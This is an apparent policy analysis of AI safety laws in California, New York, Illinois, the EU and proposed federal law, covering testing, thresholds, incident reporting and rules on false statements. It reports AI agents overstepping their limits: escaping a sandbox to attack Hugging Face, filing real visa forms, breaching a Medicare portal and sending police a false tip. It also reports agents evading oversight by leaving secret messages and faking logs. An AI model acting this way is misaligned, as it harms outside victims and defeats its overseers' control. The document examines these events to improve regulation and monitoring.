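Signatories to the Code define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin and describe the safeguards each tier requires. Their testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. In the network example, a company that stopped at three attempts would need to explain why an attacker would stop there too. Signatories also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. CSIS points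 out that the AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluation.

Each signatory still sets its own tiers. Under the Code, it is therefore easier for a company to set a high threshold than to get a low score through weak testing, though it must justify both to the Commission's AI Office.

### During training, before internal use and before release

A law can require testing during training, before the developer's own staff and software start using the model, or before its release to outsiders. The three state laws focus on release, while testing under the European Code starts earlier.

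| Moment | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| During training | No specific duty to test | Lighter evaluations at points the developer sets in advance |
| Before internal use | Framework must cover a review before "extensive" internal use; summaries go to the state periodically | Lighter evaluations where the developer has set such a point |
| Before release | Framework must cover a review before release; developer publishes a summary of results by the release date | Full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office |

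The state laws allow a company to finish a training run before it tests for any dangerous ability. By then the weights exist, and someone could steal them or staff could use them. SB 53 addresses theft through the framework's security section, but it does not require the developer to find out during training how dangerous a theft would be.

Internal use is the largest gap. SB 53 does not define "extensive" internal use. Twenty researchers trying out a model for a week would probably not qualify, while thousands of copies writing the company's software probably would. Cases in between depend on the developer's framework. The quarterly summaries also reach the state late. If a model enters internal use the day after the company sends one, almost three months can pass before the next.

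This matters more as companies withhold models from release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites an Axios report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The groups also accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

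The duty at release also has a weakness, because the developer may publish its summary at the same time as the model. Outsiders can use the summary to criticise the release decision afterwards, but they get no time to check the results before the public has access.

### Thresholds that companies set and revise

Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each model breaks into half of the test networks. The first company promised stronger safeguards if its model broke into 20 percent of the networks, while the second set its threshold at 80 percent. If both release their models without those safeguards, only the first has broken the law, even though the models are equally dangerous.

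The main defence of this arrangement is that nobody yet knows the right threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that research into AI risks could take decades to mature, and that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. Karnofsky proposed treating companies' safety commitments like early versions of software, which companies improve as they find faults in use. Such commitments would often be vague and poorly justified at first. On this view, critics would do better to look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

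The speed of the technology supports that view. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A statute that listed specific programming tests in 2022 would have become useless well before a legislature replaced it. Some risks still have no accepted test to put into law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that specialists have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

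A developer that can revise its framework to correct a mistake can also revise it to meet a launch date. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. SB 53 does not clearly prohibit such a clause. A company whose framework contains one could lower its safeguards in response to a competitor and arguably still be following its framework.

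SB 53 requires developers to justify each material change to their safety frameworks but sets no standard for the justification. A developer could meet the publication duty with either "new evidence shows that the old threshold was too strict" or "our competitors do less." The public can at least see the change and the reason, which was not guaranteed while frameworks were voluntary. An enforcer can act if the reason is false, but has little basis to act if it is true but weak.

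A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its existing safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and infers that companies will make one submission for the law and another "for real". Having two documents does not prove that the legal one is weak, and a company has good reason to be more cautious about promises that carry penalties. But if only the compliance framework counts as the framework under SB 53, a company could drop a promise in its other policy without breaching the duty to comply.

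In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that nothing really verified whether companies were following their safety plans. He said testing had to become mandatory but the requirements should stay flexible. SB 53 made compliance with the plans mandatory and kept the flexibility, which leaves open who should judge whether a plan is strict enough.

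A legislature could require developers to report the number of attempts, the tools, the model version and the uncertainty of every score, without setting a threshold for what score is too high. That would leave room for better tests and make a weak threshold much easier to recognise.

### Amodei's outline and the objection to it

Amodei published a much more demanding proposal on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five elements of a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies:

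- Developers would assess a new model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its makers intend), along with their monitoring and security, each time they begin training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a training run, internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.
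- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of banking supervision.
- After building a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISI, the federal testing centre, would set capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety measures had improved to match.

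The outline would cover all three moments for testing, and the agency, not the developer, would set the most important thresholds. Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds, which leaves the hardest part for later. The agency would face the same immature science that Karnofsky described, though it would have no product to launch.

The waiting period would be a new kind of rule because it would limit what a company does with a model in its own laboratory. Existing rules concentrate on what a model could do to the outside world. Testers would have two or three months with a model before it helped to build a more powerful one. An enforcer would need to know which model wrote which parts of a company's research code, and would need a definition of "much more capable" that a developer could apply before the wait began. Amodei says that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the initial training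 of its next model by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the approach fails for the many small custom models businesses are adopting. In September, he had told CBS News that concern about AI harming people was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

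Amodei's outline addresses much of this objection by exempting smaller companies. How well the exemption works would depend largely on its drafting, since SB 53 already leaves unclear how it applies to businesses that adapt someone else's model. The objection also has more force for a start-up that is about to enter the frontier market. Khan makes this point about a similar proposal from OpenAI, arguing that audits and tests before release would impose costs on new entrants. Those costs would depend on who pays for the tests and where the threshold lies.

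Other critics think the outline is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A more practical objection, from thezvi, is that a developer that ignored the spirit of a required risk report could game almost any specification of it. The power to block and the evaluators inside the company therefore probably matter more to the plan than the written assessments do.

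### Compulsory evaluation by a federal body

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint, proposes a federal test with less authority. The blueprint builds on the three state laws and on CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. Under its central provision, which Khan reproduces, the most capable models would have to undergo CAISI's evaluation before public release once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and would recommend mitigations, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

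Khan considers this requirement closer to advice than to a condition for release. A developer that disagreed with a finding could still release the model, though it would risk bad publicity and possible liability later. That may be enough to deter a company from ignoring a moderate risk, but it is a much less convincing safeguard against a biological attack, because compensation afterward would not undo the harm. The deadline weakens the requirement further, since permission becomes automatic if CAISI runs late, which is most likely when it is overloaded. A bill under discussion in the House implied funding of about $100 million a year, which Khan expects would go largely to hiring experts whom AI companies also want. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late.

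There is a case for OpenAI's design, because a single agency with a veto could delay useful models for poor reasons or come under political pressure to do so. Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor is a legitimate aim. Even without a veto, an independent score would be a major change, because the public could compare it with the developer's own result. In the network example, CAISI could run ten attempts where the company ran three and publish the difference. But Khan warns that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous.

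Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic took the opposite view on the veto, proposing a testing regime modelled on aviation in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. A House bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, falls between the two. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to examine the model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, so the agency could hold a model back. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, as in OpenAI's plan.

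According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify before release that a model met them. Two companies with equally dangerous models would then face the same requirement, whatever they had promised in their own frameworks.

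A federal law could also weaken existing duties. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state rules on the same risks, while Amodei and the coalition that wrote to the Senate want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Khan worries most about a gap in which developers might have no binding framework to follow, because Congress could override the state laws in a day while CAISI might need years to develop its tests.

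## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Incident reports can expose errors in a company's safety tests. But a company has to report an event only if the event fits a legal definition, and it can report only what it notices. In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating computers) attacked or misled outsiders in ways that the definitions largely did not cover, and the agents' developers often noticed late.

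### What counts as an incident in California

The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them from the developer's systems, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
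3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clauses on model weights and loss of control require a death or an injury. The clause on catastrophic risk ordinarily requires much greater harm, because the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

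California's lawmakers chose to include the injury requirement. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that they weakened a provision on hacking so that companies had to report hacking only when it caused physical harm. New York's original bill covered hacking that created only a potential for serious harm, but the state's 2026 amendment largely adopted California's definitions.

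A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and starts shutting down a hospital's computers. The clause on loss of control does not apply until a patient is harmed, so on a literal reading the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, unless the model also deceived its developer. A court might read the law more broadly, but a company lawyer could reasonably conclude that no report was due.

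The report can be very short, but it must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. If it learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to. Members of the public can file reports through the same confidential portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. If a developer decides an event does not qualify, SB 53 does not require it to report the event or keep a record of the decision.

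Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information. Perhaps five to eight companies fall under the law, so a detailed entry could easily identify one of them, and the report will probably be vague as a result.

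### Other definitions and deadlines

New York allows much less time. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test.

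The EU Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

| | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
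|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one occurred (in New York, also when it determines that one did) | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |
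| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New York: office in the Department of Financial Services; Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment in New York | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

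New York's definition of a reportable incident is far narrower than Europe's, although its 72-hour deadline looks the strictest. If a company learned that its model had carried out a damaging cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, the Code would give it five days to report, but New York's deadline usually wouldn't apply. European reports must also contain more. The initial report covers the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any connected patterns, including data on near misses.

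The US federal government imposes no comparable duty, but in October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Their definition of a "control incident" fits recent events better than the state laws do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent causes a control incident when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight, even if no one is harmed. An action counts as instructed if an outside attacker induced it, for example by planting commands in a text the agent reads.

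*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. No state law required this to be reported, on the facts Hoefer gives, but the incident closely matches the federal definition.

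### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left the test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

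Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part some days later. California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

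Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED had already reached the same conclusion. This is the natural reading of three of the four clauses.

The clauses on model weights and loss of control require a death or an injury, and no account of the attack mentions either. So neither clause applies, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its models.

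The catastrophe clause, which covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", leaves slightly more room for argument. A court would probably require harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, because those figures are part of the definition of catastrophic risk. But the clause does not repeat them, so an enforcer could argue that the risk materialises once a model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack, and that any resulting harm then counts.

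The official reading is open to serious dispute on the deception clause. KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so on a close reading the exclusion does not apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test without safeguards naturally invites evasion, and that the legislature did not want a report every time a test worked.

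There is also evidence of deception. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Snow gave his opinion more than two weeks before these findings were published. If OpenAI learned of the faked logs only later, its 15 days would arguably have started then.

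The hardest element to prove is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI could argue that its models were trying to get the answers to a test and threatened nobody's life. An enforcer could answer that models able to enter another company's systems, coordinate by the hundreds and falsify the record have two of the abilities needed for a billion-dollar attack, intrusion and concealment. The enforcer's argument seems at least as strong, but the text is unclear enough that a company could have decided in good faith not to report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that statement does not address the deception clause.

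The event fits much more easily under the European rules, as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Their definition is nearly the same, so they would have raised the same dispute. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

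California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting recommendations, which include broader reporting and a 48-hour deadline, neither of which is law yet.

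### Three more tests of the definitions

An OpenAI agent also breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by the co-founder of a security company. Without an injury, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the deception clause describes. The EU Code would probably have required a report within five days of OpenAI learning of the breach, since its wording on cybersecurity breaches is not limited to victims in Europe. But that report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code's reporting deadlines would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

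On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September, and Hoefer reports that Anthropic notified the police in early October. The incident falls outside SB 53 unless the model also deceived Anthropic. It probably falls outside the European deadlines too, because the tip apparently caused no serious harm, though it could have if detectives had acted on it against an innocent person. The federal practices cover it, because they list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, but they are voluntary.

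The public knows least about the largest group of incidents. California's complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to TechRadar's commentary, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, but its author counted most likely over 80 from company reports and documented cases. That count covers four companies and may use a different definition from the complaint's, so it does not show how many of OpenAI's cases are public. SB 53 would cover the OpenAI cases that involved an injury or the kind of deception it specifies, and the EU Code would cover those that led to a serious breach or another listed harm. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents, so outsiders cannot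 tell which ones either would cover.

### Discovery and occurrence

All of these laws count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of an incident. In Philadelphia, that took 72 days. If SB 53 had covered the false tip, its 15-day deadline would have given Anthropic until about 13 October to report it, 87 days after the event. New York's 72-hour rule would have moved the deadline to about 1 October. That would have shortened the wait by only 12 days, because most of the delay came before discovery.

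SB 53 counts the 15-day reporting deadline from discovery of the incident, although the California Assembly's committee analysis described the duty as a report "within 15 days of the incident". Counting from discovery is fairer to a company that had no way of knowing about an incident, but it gives companies no reason to look for one.

Suppose two developers each have 40 reportable incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely and finds 36, while the other is careless and finds ten. Both report every incident they find and meet their deadlines, but the careless developer appears to have the safer models. The careful developer also attracts more questions from regulators and journalists.

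The events of 2026 suggest that developers can miss incidents until they have a reason to search for them. After the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

New York's wording partly addresses this, because the 72 hours begin once a developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it has not concluded that one did. If engineers at OpenAI had seen clear evidence that agents were outside the test environment, the 72 hours might have started before Hugging Face called, provided the event qualified. Under the European Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is similarly enough. Neither rule clearly covers an automatic alert that nobody reads or activity that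 nobody logged.

A duty to monitor would address those cases. It could require developers to record what their agents do, store the records where the agents cannot change them, and review them within a fixed time. The law could then count the reporting deadline from the latest date on which a proper review would have found the event. If the law had covered the false tip and required Anthropic to review its agents' outside communications every seven days, the report would have been due by 9 August.

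Parts of such a duty already exist. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, so the company must meet whatever monitoring standard it has promised. The EU Code goes further and requires signatories to document relevant information before an incident occurs, because evidence may otherwise disappear. Signatories also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Those searches can find an attack that became public, but not a false tip that only the police had seen.

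The federal practices are more specific. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several, such as setting each agent's permitted scope of action and placing decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside that scope. The practices also include operators attacking their own monitoring systems to see what gets through, and having a policy for shutting agents down if the monitoring fails. GovAI recommends that legislators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to it.

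The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so TechRadar's commentary advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim and to rely on records made by the systems it touched. A law that listed specific monitoring tools would quickly become outdated. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still examining how logging should change for AI, and participants in its workshop warned that failures may unfold faster than people can react. Instead of prescribing tools, a law could have inspectors test how well monitoring works. An inspector could have an agent take a harmless forbidden action without warning the monitoring team, and record how long the team took to notice.

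### Authorities, the public and victims

Under SB 53, a company can report an incident to a state office without telling the public, who may later see only an anonymised line in a yearly summary. By contrast, the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the two companies, while the state held that it was not entitled to a report.

A company can give an authority details that would be unsafe to publish because they would help an attacker. The authority can also ask further questions and compare incidents at rival companies. Publication lets other developers check for the same fault and lets outsiders test the company's account. When the company controls publication, it also decides which questions outsiders can investigate. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The researchers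 also agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

Victims have the weakest legal position, although they need to know about an incident most urgently. California's data-breach law requires a hacked company to disclose that it was hacked, but KQED found no similar public duty for a developer whose model did the hacking. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to other American authorities but doesn't mention foreign governments or affected companies. The federal practices encourage early public disclosure where appropriate. A simple addition to the state laws would require developers to tell an identifiable victim as soon as they learn of the intrusion, since the victim may need to change passwords or warn its users long before an investigation is finished.

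### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides incidents into events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than harmful events and often have the same causes. In hospital studies the paper summarises, 82 percent of safety events caused no injury and fewer than 1 percent caused a serious injury, so a system that recorded only serious injuries would miss almost all of the evidence.

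The airline industry learned from a crash in 1974 that near misses should be reported beyond the company involved. Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington and narrowly cleared a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. On 1 December, a TWA airliner on the same approach descended too early and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

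In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who report. Its analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out warnings. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system doesn't cover accidents, which operators must report to federal investigators.

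Two AI incidents preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Reuters reporting cited by Mission Local. Google's Gemini carried out a breach the same month, and Google took about four months to confirm it. If other developers had heard of these incidents by June, they might have tightened their test environments before the July attack. But the companies could only have reported incidents they had noticed by then, so near-miss reporting would achieve little without better monitoring.

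Incident reporting for AI would depend more on compulsory records than aviation's does, and less on individuals coming forward. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it and can report it personally, and there are so many pilots that removing the name usually protects whoever wrote the report. In AI, the evidence often sits in logs that belong to one of a few companies, and a description of the model and the test may identify the company even without its name.

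*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Dixon and Frase (2024) had earlier proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Britain has not yet legislated, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in British AI regulation.

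### Objections to wider reporting

Wider reporting could send officials more trivial cases than they can handle. An agent that tries to open a forbidden file and fails has arguably had a near miss. If this happened in one of every 10,000 sessions, a company running a million agent sessions a day would have to file 100 reports a day. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

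Much of this problem depends on the reporting threshold. The federal definition of a near miss requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, which would exclude most blocked attempts. The law could require prompt, separate reports when an agent gets past a control, and periodic totals for the rest. In California, developers could include the totals in the existing quarterly summaries on internal use. The number of serious cases looks manageable. Even if all of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control had happened in one month, the state would have received about three reports a day.

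Security is a more difficult objection. A useful report may describe how a model got around its safeguards, or name a victim whose systems are still open to attack. A state office that collected such reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. SB 53 requires the office to restrict access to reports on internal use and exempts incident reports from public records requests, but neither rule stops a capable intruder. It would be safer for companies to keep the most dangerous technical details themselves, under a duty to preserve them, and let officials inspect them on site. The central report would then cover what happened, which control failed and whether others need to act.

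Companies also worry that a candid report will become evidence against them. Hoefer points out that a record of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The worry is well founded, since OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control now appears in the state's complaint against it. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, it does not keep the reported facts out of court.

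GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Without one, a duty to report near misses would still produce more information than current laws do, but companies would have a strong reason to describe each event as narrowly as they could. Companies considering hiding an incident would also have to weigh the risk that the victim might discover it, since victims can detect attacks themselves, as Hugging Face did with the July attack on its systems.

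## When a safety statement counts as false

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large frontier developers also must not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own safety frameworks. These prohibitions cover a company that misleads the public about a safety test by inventing a result, omitting one, or publishing an accurate figure that gives a false impression. Neither prohibition applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

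### The elements

To show a breach, California's attorney general would have to prove that the company made a statement on one of these subjects, that the statement was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The text does not require proof that anyone believed the statement or that it caused harm.

The rule covers statements of every kind, including transparency reports and a chief executive's interviews, but only if they concern the framework or catastrophic risk, as defined in AGORA's text of the law. It therefore covers a false score on a biological weapons test, but not a false claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm, even if many people rely on that claim. Because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information, a company that falsely claimed its model never repeats published recipes for a toxin could argue that the claim did not concern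 catastrophic risk.

A statement is false if it contradicts the facts, for example if a company reports a test on 20 simulated networks but used only 12. It is misleading if it is accurate but gives the reader a wrong impression. SB 53 does not define "materially". In securities cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable investor would have thought the fact important, and a California court could ask the same about a reasonable regulator or customer. Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model breaks into 50 percent of the test networks. Reporting 21 percent instead of 20 would probably be immaterial, but reporting 49 instead of 51 would matter.

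SB 53 does not mention omissions. Leaving something out breaks the rule against misleading statements only if it makes the rest of the statement misleading, so a company that makes no statement does not break it. However, a large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under its framework and their results, and silence about these can breach that separate duty. The duty does not cover tests outside the framework.

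The attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, but the company's state of mind matters to the exception, which protects a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. If managers sincerely believed a false score because nobody had checked a broken test, they were honest but perhaps not reasonable, and the company could lose its protection. SB 53 does not specify who must prove that the exception applies, but courts ordinarily require this of the party relying on it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added the exception to address opponents' concerns.

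The exception covers only statements. It does not excuse a developer that fails to comply with its framework, even if the failure was an honest mistake.

### New York's two versions

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) paraphrases it. The March 2026 amendment replaced this rule with California's wording.

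| | New York, as signed in December 2025 | California, and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | State must prove that the developer knew | No proof of knowledge needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Omissions | Expressly covered | Covered if they make a statement misleading |
| Place | Documents produced under the Act | Anywhere |
| Subject | Anything in those documents | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the framework |

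The amended rule is stricter on carelessness. A company that published a score from a broken test nobody had checked would not have breached the original rule, because it did not know the score was wrong. The original was stricter on concealment, since a company that knowingly left a bad result out of a required document would have broken it even if the remaining text was not misleading. The original Act also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The law firm Davis Polk does not list that requirement among the duties in the final version, and a false result is much harder to prove without such records.

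The amendment also left a gap in enforcement. Davis Polk notes that New York can hold a large frontier developer liable for false statements about its framework, but that the Act provides no way to enforce its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have run every test in its framework would face a penalty. If it falsely claimed that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, it would break the law, but the state might have no way to punish it directly. The state could still argue that a transparency report with invented results breaches the separate duty to summarise the real ones.

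### Publications, reports to an agency and sworn certificates

Developers publish most of their safety statements, and outside researchers can sometimes check those against the model. They can't check the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, because these summaries are confidential. A false summary may go unchallenged unless an official or a company employee notices the error. The rule against false statements applies to both the published statements and the summaries, but SB 53 does not require anyone to sign either. If a summary turns out to be false, the state may have a case against the company without being able to establish who knew it was false.

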